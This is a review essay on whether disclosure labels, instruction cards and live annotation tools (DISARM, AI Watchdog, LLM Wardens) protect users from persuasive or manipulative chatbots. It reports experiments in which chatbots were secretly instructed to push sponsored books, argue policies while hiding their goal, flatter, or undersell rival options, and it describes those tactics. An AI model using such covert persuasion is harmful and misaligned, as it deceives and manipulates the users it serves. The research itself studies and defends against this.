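Disclosure labels often fail to make readers recognise advertising. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people news-style articles that companies had paid for, and fewer than one in ten recognised them as advertising. Eye tracking showed that a label in the middle of the text drew more looks than one at the top. In *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) advise legislators to require that disclosures stay visible for at least three seconds and include a written explanation of any logo. *Empty Transparency?* describes an early experiment by Kruikemeier and colleagues, in which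 a label on a targeted political Facebook post helped people recognise it as an advertisement if they noticed the label. People who notice labels may be warier to begin with, so that comparison probably overstates the label's effect.

Readers who take in a disclosure tend to think less of the message. Eisend and colleagues (2020) pooled some 60 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosures made people more likely to recognise advertising and less favourable to the brand.

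The effect also depends on what readers already know. Boerman and colleagues showed people a Facebook advertisement posted by either a brand or a celebrity, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label made people more likely to recognise the advertisement only when a celebrity had posted it. Readers already know that a brand wants to sell its product, but a celebrity might simply like it, and people tend to read behaviour as a sign of genuine feeling even when money explains it better. People who recognised the celebrity's post as advertising trusted it less, and those with less trust were less willing to like, share or comment on it. The researchers randomised only the label and the source, so the relationships between recognition, trust and willingness to engage are correlations.

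A chatbot is probably more like the celebrity than the brand. People go to it with a question and may take its answer as impartial advice, so under the theory, disclosing a sponsor should make a difference.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they couldn't see well, using a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Advisers who earned more from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this conflict of interest. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had added, so their estimates were worse than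 those of people who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects the other person to discount his figure may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel freer to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning.

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Once the adviser had admitted that he stood to gain, rejecting the advice meant either denying him the money or implying that he was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could choose in private.

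People who use a chatbot at home may feel less of this pressure, because they choose in private and few would worry about costing it a commission. Exaggeration is a more serious concern. Once the company behind a chatbot knows that users will see a notice, it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions to make it exaggerate more, even though the chatbot itself has no guilt for the notice to relieve.

### Sponsored books in a chatbot's recommendations

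Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a disclosure on shoppers. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. For each person, the software randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

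One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the plainest version, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the other versions, it was instructed to push the sponsored books hard.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
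|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades but hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection accuracy by asking participants which books the chatbot or search page had favoured, then calculating the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

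The group with a disclosure saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and then saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted product. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the group without a disclosure, but the difference was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that existing kinds of disclosure may not be enough to protect users.

The experiment does not rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points, or one shopper in eight, to an increase of 1.1 points. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.7 points, they would have needed about 1,200 people in each group instead of 400. They also ran the version without labels in January and the one with labels in February, so shoppers were not randomly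 assigned to see the labels.

Even the largest benefit within that interval would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 points over the plain chatbot. The disclosure removed about a sixth of that increase, or a little over a third at the top of the interval.

Surprisingly, six in ten people said they had noticed no bias, even after a warning and a session full of labels. They may still have seen the labels, since the researchers asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, and someone who sees an openly labelled promotion may not think of it as bias. The researchers never asked whether participants remembered the warning or the labels, so we can't tell which shoppers missed the disclosure and which read it and didn't mind.

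The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books, since seeing "Sponsored" beside one book gave a shopper no reason to suspect that the chatbot had undersold the other four. Salvi and colleagues found that the models praised the sponsored books and subtly undersold the others. The models attached caveats to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics predicted whether shoppers chose a sponsored book more strongly than any kind of praise did. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

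Unlike the human advisers in the coin experiment, the models barely changed their tactics when the labels were present, even though their instructions mentioned them. The exception was that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance.

Instructing the chatbot to hide its promotional intent reduced sponsored choices far more than telling shoppers about the promotion did. The chatbot toned down its tactics, and sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points compared with the open hard sell. Shoppers still chose far more sponsored books than with the plain chatbot, and only 14.6% of them noticed any bias.

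At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the group that had seen labels, the share keeping their book fell from 38.8% to 33.8%, about the same drop as in the group without labels. Salvi and colleagues infer that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, gave people information that the labels had not. Still, a large majority of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

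### A card that shows the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosed much more. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence to win people over to the policy, and not to reveal that goal. The survey described the conversation to all participants as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy".

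A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, stating that they were talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires this kind of notice. The rest saw the same card with an added disclosure of intent, which began, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would defend. Below this, the card showed the main part of the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order not to mention its goal, and noted that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and the banner above and below the chat repeated the main point.

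| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) | Disagreed openly in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| "AI-generated", plus purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a difference of 0.06 points between the AI label and no notice (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). They had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 3.7 points as negligible, so this is good evidence that the label had little or no effect. The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.77 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.36 to 9.19).

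People who saw the instructions responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. On seven-point scales, they scored 0.71 higher than the AI-label group on awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.49 higher on looking for flaws and mentally arguing back. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. They also wrote more messages, an average of 3.4 compared with 3.0 in the group without a notice, so they resisted more despite hearing more of the chatbot's case. However, participants rated their awareness and arguing only after giving their final opinions, so the experiment doesn't prove that these caused the smaller shift in opinion.

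About 79% of the group that saw the intent disclosure remembered it afterwards, compared with nearly 98% who remembered the AI label in the group that saw only that label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who remembered it. They divide the average effect by the difference in recall between the groups, which assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who later forgot it. Some of those people may have read it, argued with the chatbot and then forgotten why, so 8.6 is probably somewhat too high.

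The researchers also report that the disclosure had a protective effect on all 60 policies, but this does not show that the effect was equally strong for all of them. Each policy had only about eight participants per notice, too few for a reliable estimate on its own, so the statistical model pulled every policy's estimate towards the overall average.

A greater worry is that the outcome was self-reported. A person who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not like to admit that it succeeded, so she could move the slider less than her opinion has moved. The open disagreement in the chats suggests that people engaged critically during the conversation, but some of them may have been showing that they were not easily led. A follow-up survey some weeks later that didn't mention the chatbot would be a better test.

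Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they told participants about the chatbot's goal, its method, and its orders to conceal the goal all together. Any of these could have caused the effect. Learning of the concealment may have been especially damaging, since an order to hide something suggests it is worth hiding. A campaign that openly called its chatbot an advocate would have no such order to disclose, and might lose less of its influence.

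The chatbot also could not adapt to the notice, because its server never received information about which one a participant had seen. This kept the comparison clean but excluded the response that Cain and colleagues would have predicted. A real campaign would know about its own disclosure and could instruct the chatbot to joke about it, or to open with a concession and so win back some trust.

### Does it matter that an AI wrote the message?

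Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that their AI label failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. About 98% of those who saw no label knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of that group mistakenly remembered seeing a label. This explanation is reasonable but limited, since a label can also fail when it gives most readers new information.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had generated it, others read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author. Only 31% of those who saw no author guessed that an AI had written the message, while nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label therefore changed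 many people's beliefs about the author, but it did not noticeably change how much the message persuaded them. Opinions about the policy moved by 9.74 points on average across all groups, and the shift differed by 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96).

The word "expert" may have made the message more credible and offset some distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people have strong views, and collected their data in 2024, when public attitudes to AI may have been different. Older participants did respond less to the message when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written.

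Earlier research often seemed to show that AI labels weaken a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages from GPT-3 once they knew the source. But people can find an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In a third experiment from the survey, learning that advice came from an AI made its source seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to use the advice. The banners about flattery showed the same gap between perception and influence.

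Some of the contrary evidence is about beliefs rather than ratings. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, more so among people who thought they were talking to a human. But Boissin and colleagues, whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, found that such conversations were about equally persuasive whether or not people thought they were talking to a human.

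Labels on pictures have a clearer effect. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with showing no label. The difference from text makes sense because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone was there with a camera, so learning that an AI generated it removes the evidence. But a reader can consider the reasons and facts in an argument for paying college athletes regardless of who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues make a similar point about their own messages, which were factual and logical and had been checked by them for errors.

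### Why the political disclosure had more effect than the shopping labels

In the political experiment, the intent disclosure removed about 54% of the chatbot's influence, with an interval from roughly 35% to 73%. In the bookshop experiment, the warning and labels removed about 17%, with an interval that extends up to 37%. These ranges barely overlap, so the political disclosure probably worked better, but saying that one worked and the other failed would overstate the difference. The outcome measures also differed. Shoppers picked a book they expected to receive, whereas the political participants moved a slider, which makes it easier to appear independent.

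The political card contained the chatbot's instructions, while the shoppers learned only which products would be promoted. But people don't seem to need the details for a warning to work, at least in politics, because Orchinik and Rand's general warnings reduced political persuasion nearly as much as the full instructions did. Both the general warnings and the card give people a reason to think the chatbot's evidence is one-sided. An AI label gives no such reason, and neither does the word "Sponsored", which many shoppers may think refers to the book's publisher rather than to the chatbot's description of the book.

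Shoppers also usually had no earlier opinion to return to, unlike people arguing with a political chatbot. They had to choose among books they might never have heard of, and their information about all of them came from the chatbot they had decided to distrust. The stakes were low too. The sponsored book was one of five that matched the shopper's request, and a publisher's payment is a weak reason to reject a novel that sounds good.

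If the card works because users have an earlier opinion to return to, it should help more when the chatbot argues against that opinion than when it pushes them further in a direction they already favour. The political experiment could help test this, because the chatbot defended its assigned policy whatever the participant thought, and initial opinions varied widely around an average of about 50 out of 100. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on people's initial support. But the tests they report for this concern anger and arguing back, and don't show whether the card reduced opinion change as much among supporters as among opponents.

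A person may also need to see which way the influence is pushing. She can see this in an open argument, so even a general warning helps, but it is harder to see when a writing assistant finishes her sentences. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes research in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor the change. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people both before and after the task that the AI was biased, "and nothing helped."

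A writer who is warned only that the assistant is biased must work out which way it leans from fragments of sentences while composing her own. The warning may also come too late to undo the effect of having put the argument in her own words. Either problem would explain the result, and testing a warning that names the assistant's position would help to tell them apart. If people are influenced because they don't know which way the assistant leans, telling them should work about as well as it did in the political chats.

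*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of influence that people couldn't see. In the study, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. The researchers told them about it before the third of four conversations. Ratings then fell, and the gap between the two versions shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33.

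Ratings fell after the disclosure, but the researchers found no clear sign that the adapting chatbot's effect on opinions changed. Over the whole experiment, it moved people 0.57 points further towards its side on a seven-point scale. Knowing about the sensors doesn't show people which sentences their pulse has shaped, so they have little to correct. The evidence is thin because, with only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a substantial change in opinions. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so boredom or fatigue might explain the lower ratings.

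A more direct test would repeat the bookshop experiment with different disclosures. One group of shoppers could see the ordinary labels, and another the actual instruction to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive to the user". A third could also see neutral catalogue descriptions of all five books. If the instruction alone reduced sponsored choices, the labels had given shoppers too little information. If sponsored choices fell only when shoppers saw the neutral descriptions, the problem was that they had no other source of information about the books.

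### When resistance is a mistake

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card made people harder to persuade but didn't necessarily improve their judgement. The chatbot argued using factual claims, many of which may have been true. The researchers took its instructions from an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others.

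If a similar share of the claims was accurate here, and the card made people doubt true and false claims alike, it prevented more true beliefs than false ones. Their opinions would still have moved less, which is what the experiment measured.

Still, there is a good argument for some discount. A campaign's chatbot picks the facts that help its cause, so even if every one is true, a careful reader should be less persuaded by them than by the same facts from an impartial source. The card therefore gives her relevant information. How large the discount should be depends on what the chatbot left out, which varies by policy. The experiment doesn't show that a reduction of half was right on average, or that people discounted more where the case was weaker.

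Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. A study that did the same could also ask participants to rate the accuracy of a few claims from their own chats, half of them correct and half incorrect. The ratings would show whether the card made people more discerning or only more doubtful.

AI labels can produce the second result. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that this skepticism applies even to headlines that are true or human-made. By the same reasoning, the failure of labels to reduce persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is no cause for alarm, because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. A reader who discounted a sound message because an AI wrote it would have been making a mistake.

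Disclosure can also hurt honest persuaders. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them. All three groups talked to the same chatbot for the same campaign, so these reactions came from the disclosure and not from any difference in what the campaign did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people and build support. A health ministry that published its chatbot's instructions would look worse than one that didn't, so it has a reason not to publish them unless the law makes everyone disclose.

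*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides the clearest case of a warning that may have done harm. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with the consensus among economists. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the consensus view while remaining truthful. Before the chat, some of them read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One version included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. If the economists are right about these questions, the warnings kept people in error, and anyone who wanted the public to disbelieve an accurate chatbot could use the same method.

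## Do live annotations on a chatbot's replies change what users believe and do?

A live annotation, unlike a banner or a card, comments on the reply a user is reading, so it could make her doubt the bad replies without making her doubt the good ones. In three experiments from 2026, researchers secretly gave a chatbot a goal, and people who saw live annotations moved less towards that goal. Only one of the three also tested the annotations on an honest chatbot. In that experiment, the annotations seem to have put some people off good advice, but they protected far more people from bad advice.

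### What a DISARM user sees

Kynnedy Smith and colleagues built DISARM, a layer of commentary over an ordinary chat window, described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. A user might ask whether she can trust companies with her data. The researchers have instructed the chatbot to convince her that companies generally act in their users' best interests, and never to reveal this aim.

For the first three replies, she sees nothing unusual. Then a notice appears in the middle of her screen. It states that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply, which is emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear under any earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic, so she learns that the pressure began while the conversation still felt normal. After a short tutorial, the interface stays in the background and offers three things:

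- **Tags.** A small label under each manipulative reply names the kind of pressure.
- **Explanations.** If she clicks on a reply, the interface highlights the manipulative phrase and names the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. It also explains how the tactic may be working on her and which hidden incentive it may serve.
- **A summary.** Modelled on a nutrition label, it gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and incentives, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. It shrinks to a button that grows and wiggles after each new manipulative reply.

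The researchers settled on this design after watching 12 people use a prototype with a detailed panel beside the chat, which listed every tactic and incentive so far. Participants rarely used the panel because they found the amount of information overwhelming and preferred to get on with the conversation. They did read the tags, which took no effort. One participant had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags gave them a name for it. People saw less point in the annotations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main trial.

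Before each reply, the chatbot plans which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and the interface displays that plan, so DISARM doesn't have to detect anything. No real manipulator would supply this information, and the researchers' attempt to infer tactics from the text alone failed. The trial therefore tests what annotations could do if a tool always had access to the chatbot's intentions.

### How far beliefs moved

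In the main trial, 488 Americans rated their belief in eight statements from 0 to 100. They then picked a topic from a shortlist of those where their belief and confidence were lowest. Everyone exchanged seven to ten messages with the same manipulative chatbot; 238 people used DISARM and 250 used a plain chat window.

Belief in the chatbot's target statement rose by 15.3 points in the plain window and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a 78% smaller increase. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% CI 7.9 to 16.3; d = 0.50 before adjustment). Given this interval, DISARM could have prevented anywhere from about half of the increase to all of it.

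The 78% figure is probably too low because of how participants got their topics. When people rate something unusually low, their next rating tends to be higher even if nothing has happened in between, so some of the rise in both groups probably came from this and not from the chatbot. The 12-point difference would still be right. But if 3 points of each group's rise had nothing to do with the chatbot, DISARM removed nearly all of the chatbot's influence. The same effect may help explain why people's confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

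DISARM users could read the hidden incentive during the chat, and afterwards they rated a statement expressing it. As with the political chatbot's card, some people may also have been unwilling to admit that their opinions had changed, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

The annotations also changed what people thought of the chatbot, again on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Plain window | DISARM | d |
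|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Its advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 | −0.68 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

The largest such change under the banners about flattery was 0.18. Unlike those banners, DISARM clearly changed both perception and influence.

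Learning about the chatbot's tactics during the conversation seems to matter more than learning about them afterwards. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the tactics and the chatbot's hidden incentive, and asked them to rate the advice again. People who had used the plain window lowered their intention to act on the advice from 4.24 to 3.63, which was still above the 3.23 that DISARM users gave before the explanation. The comparison isn't perfect, because people may have wanted their second rating to be consistent with the one they gave a few minutes earlier.

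General trust in AI assistants also fell in both groups, which Smith and colleagues attribute to using a manipulative chatbot. But they took the second measurement after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the explanation could have caused the fall. The groups differed on one question, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Belief that they do fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among DISARM users and hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54). Annotations on one manipulative chatbot may therefore make people a little more suspicious of other AI assistants.

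### What people wrote back

The researchers also sorted all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. Users did not resist in 40.5% of them, writing things like "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". They argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, tried to steer the chatbot's replies in 24.0%, and expressed disbelief, unease or anger in 7.0%. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%.

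Smith and colleagues infer that awareness of manipulation often doesn't lead people to push back. The count is weak evidence for this because it covers whole conversations, including messages sent before the first notice. Those made up roughly a third of the eight or so messages the average participant sent. The researchers also didn't categorize messages from the plain window, so the figures can't show whether DISARM made people resist more.

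Some of what they count as pushback is doubtful too. One example of steering the chatbot is "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs", which a user might well write because she is about to follow the advice. Conversely, a user who thanks the chatbot may have decided to ignore it.

People who pushed back less moved further towards the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28). But people who are hard to persuade probably push back more anyway, so this doesn't show that pushing back protects anyone.

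The chatbot was instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so any pushback that DISARM encouraged would also have reduced the pressure. This may have made resistance look more effective than it would usually be, because a sales chatbot might change tactics and press harder.

### Would a single notice have worked as well?

The plain window had no warnings, so the 12-point difference measures the combined effect of the notice, tutorial, tags, explanations and summary. The trial can't show which of these were needed to produce it.

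The opening notice may well have produced much of the effect in the DISARM trial. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, one paragraph of general warning before a political conversation cut opinion change by about half. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this added no measurable protection. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. If a similar paragraph had removed half of the shift in the DISARM trial, the rest of the interface would account for only 4 or 5 of the 12 points. This is a rough comparison because the topics and chatbots were different. A third group that saw only the opening notice would have shown how much of the effect came from the notice alone.

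It is also uncertain whether naming tactics helps people resist them. DISARM takes its chatbot, list of 17 tactics and measure of belief from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In that earlier study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and the researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. The nine resulting scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

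Random variation in people's ratings doesn't fully explain this. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict each person's final belief, the predicted and actual shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, though the models had the advantage of seeing the person's starting belief. Still, a phrase that sounds manipulative may not be the one that persuades. A tag could point to flattery while a sober but one-sided argument wins the reader over. If so, DISARM users may benefit from knowing that the chatbot has a hidden goal, rather than from the highlighting of particular phrases.

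Most importantly for calibration, DISARM users never used an honest chatbot, so the trial can't distinguish careful readers from people who rejected everything after the first notice. The outcome measure can't distinguish them either, because some of the target statements are partly true. For example, someone who became a little more convinced that AI can provide emotional or mental health support wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Even with this chatbot, the researchers could have tested for careful reading by asking participants to rate individual replies. If DISARM sharpened their judgement, participants should have marked down the tagged replies more than the untagged ones.

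### A watchdog that barks at some replies

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that mixed manipulative chatbot replies with ordinary ones. The warning tool is an animated dog that sits beside the chat. When a separate language model classifies a reply as manipulative, the dog barks and the user sees a message with the suspected tactic and a question about the reply.

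The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a presentation on the pros and cons of social media. Of its 28 replies, the researchers scripted ten to contain a "dark pattern", a design that steers people by exploiting their habits of thought. Each task included all five types:

- **Sycophancy:** a compliment on the user's taste or instincts, followed by a suggestion.
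- **Brand bias:** a warm description of one option and a single flat sentence about its rival.
- **Anthropomorphism:** a claim to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** a topic the user never raised, introduced as if it followed from her question.
- **Harmful generation:** advice that ignores a risk, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

After each of these replies, participants decided whether to accept the suggestion or, for brand bias, chose between the two options. They could also click a small flag on any reply they thought contained a dark pattern. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups received a briefing on the five patterns before they started (prebunking), and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups saw alerts during the chat, which one group could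 dismiss and the other had to answer with a typed reply before continuing.

| Group | Followed manipulative suggestions | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No watchdog | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

No version of the watchdog significantly increased flagging, the main outcome chosen in advance. On the secondary outcome, following the suggestions, only the dismissable alerts differed significantly from the control group after a correction for multiple comparisons, with a reduction of 18 points. The 95% interval is about 8 to 28 points, based on the averages and standard deviations in the paper, so the alerts probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

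The experiment is too small to show which version is best. The two kinds of alert differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so requiring a written reply may have made the alerts less effective or made no difference. The two briefings had almost identical results. An unplanned analysis combining them gives a reduction of 12 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20, so the briefings probably helped, even though neither had a significant effect by itself.

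Requiring users to respond to each alert in writing is a form of cognitive forcing, which has reduced over-reliance on AI in some simpler tasks. Here, it would have been tiresome. Based on the classifier's error counts, the average participant in either alert group would have seen about 13 alerts in 28 chatbot replies, including about four on replies that the researchers had scripted as ordinary. Having to write a response 13 times while planning a holiday may lead people to type anything to dismiss the alert, and the software accepted any text, however short.

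The clearest evidence that the alerts improved decisions comes from a choice between two real hotels in Paris, because one was worse on both measures that participants could check through links. It had a lower rating and a higher price, but the chatbot praised it. In the control group, 15 of 30 people chose the worse hotel, compared with 4 of 30 who saw dismissable alerts. This was only one of ten decisions, and the choice was hypothetical.

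Most of the other decisions had no wrong answer, so following the chatbot was not necessarily a mistake. The study also included choices after ordinary replies, to make the manipulative replies less conspicuous, but the paper doesn't report how often people accepted the suggestions in them. Without that rate, the 18-point reduction could mean that people became more selective or that they became warier of every suggestion. The second explanation is a real possibility because the dog barks at nearly half of what the chatbot writes.

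The flattery result has the same gap. People followed 77% of the suggestions that came with a compliment, more than for any other pattern, and flagged only 4% of the flattering replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that flattery strongly shaped people's choices, but people might have accepted the same suggestions just as often without the compliment. The rate for brand bias was much lower, at 29%, but people there chose between two named options instead of accepting or declining one.

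A compliment on someone's taste in museums is also much milder than the flattery in the quarrel experiments, where the chatbot told people they had been in the right. None of the three experiments on live annotations tested the annotations on that kind of advice.

### Recognising manipulation without resisting it, and the reverse

In the watchdog experiment, 80% of participants flagged nothing. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues later asked how present dark patterns had been, the five groups' average answers ranged from 3.1 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly. The group with dismissable alerts had the lowest average even though its choices had changed most, so these participants apparently resisted more manipulation without recognising more of it.

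Flagging is a poor test of recognition, though. Participants gained nothing by doing it. The control group and the two alert groups had not been briefed on dark patterns, and in the alert groups the dog had usually pointed out the reply already, so participants had little reason to flag it again. The two groups that had read the definitions flagged the most.

The ratings afterwards are harder to explain away. People may have responded to the dog's question but not accepted its accusation. For example, a user can decide to compare two hotels' prices without concluding that a chatbot is manipulating her.

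People recognise far more manipulation when they are looking for it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people examples of 11 dark patterns in chatbot replies. On average, participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11, and 31 people noticed the favouritism towards a brand. Some examples were blatant, such as a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor, but attention probably explains much of the difference from the watchdog experiment, since someone planning a trip is thinking about Paris rather than how the chatbot phrases its suggestions.

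Noticing a chatbot's influence doesn't guarantee that people will resist it either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues in which people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In their own experiment, participants flagged anthropomorphism more often than any other pattern (14%) but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with it. Participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more replies (r = 0.19) but were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot (r = −0.07).

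Some of this is sensible. A user may realise that a chatbot cannot remember the smell of a bakery and still want to visit it. Likewise, the shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues who kept their sponsored books after the debriefing may simply have liked them. A choice is a failure of resistance only if the person would have chosen differently without the manipulation, and few of these experiments can show that for individual people.

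### Annotations on an honest chatbot

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing calibration, because its 120 participants used both honest and manipulative assistants. Each person completed four tasks: hiring one of two candidates, deciding which files a coding assistant could access, choosing a business plan to present to a board, and picking one of three investment funds. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the tasks, such as selling the fund with a high broker's fee, and gave honest help in the other two.

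Some participants also had a "warden", a second language model that read the conversation and sent them messages when it suspected manipulation. The assistant couldn't see these messages, and the warden couldn't block anything.

Manipulative assistants achieved their hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced their success in all four tasks, though the 19-point reduction in hiring was not statistically significant. When the assistant was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 points lower with a warden. With about 120 honest conversations in each group, the margin of error is around 10 points, so the true drop could be zero or about twice as large.

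These results suggest that people with a warden were better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more distrustful. Suppose that 90% of people without a warden followed the honest assistant's good advice. With a warden, 81.4% would do so. If we treat the manipulative assistants' success rates as the share of bad advice that people accepted, then d′, which measures this ability to discriminate, would rise from about 0.9 to 1.4. But users had the warden's help, and they might judge no better than before once it was gone.

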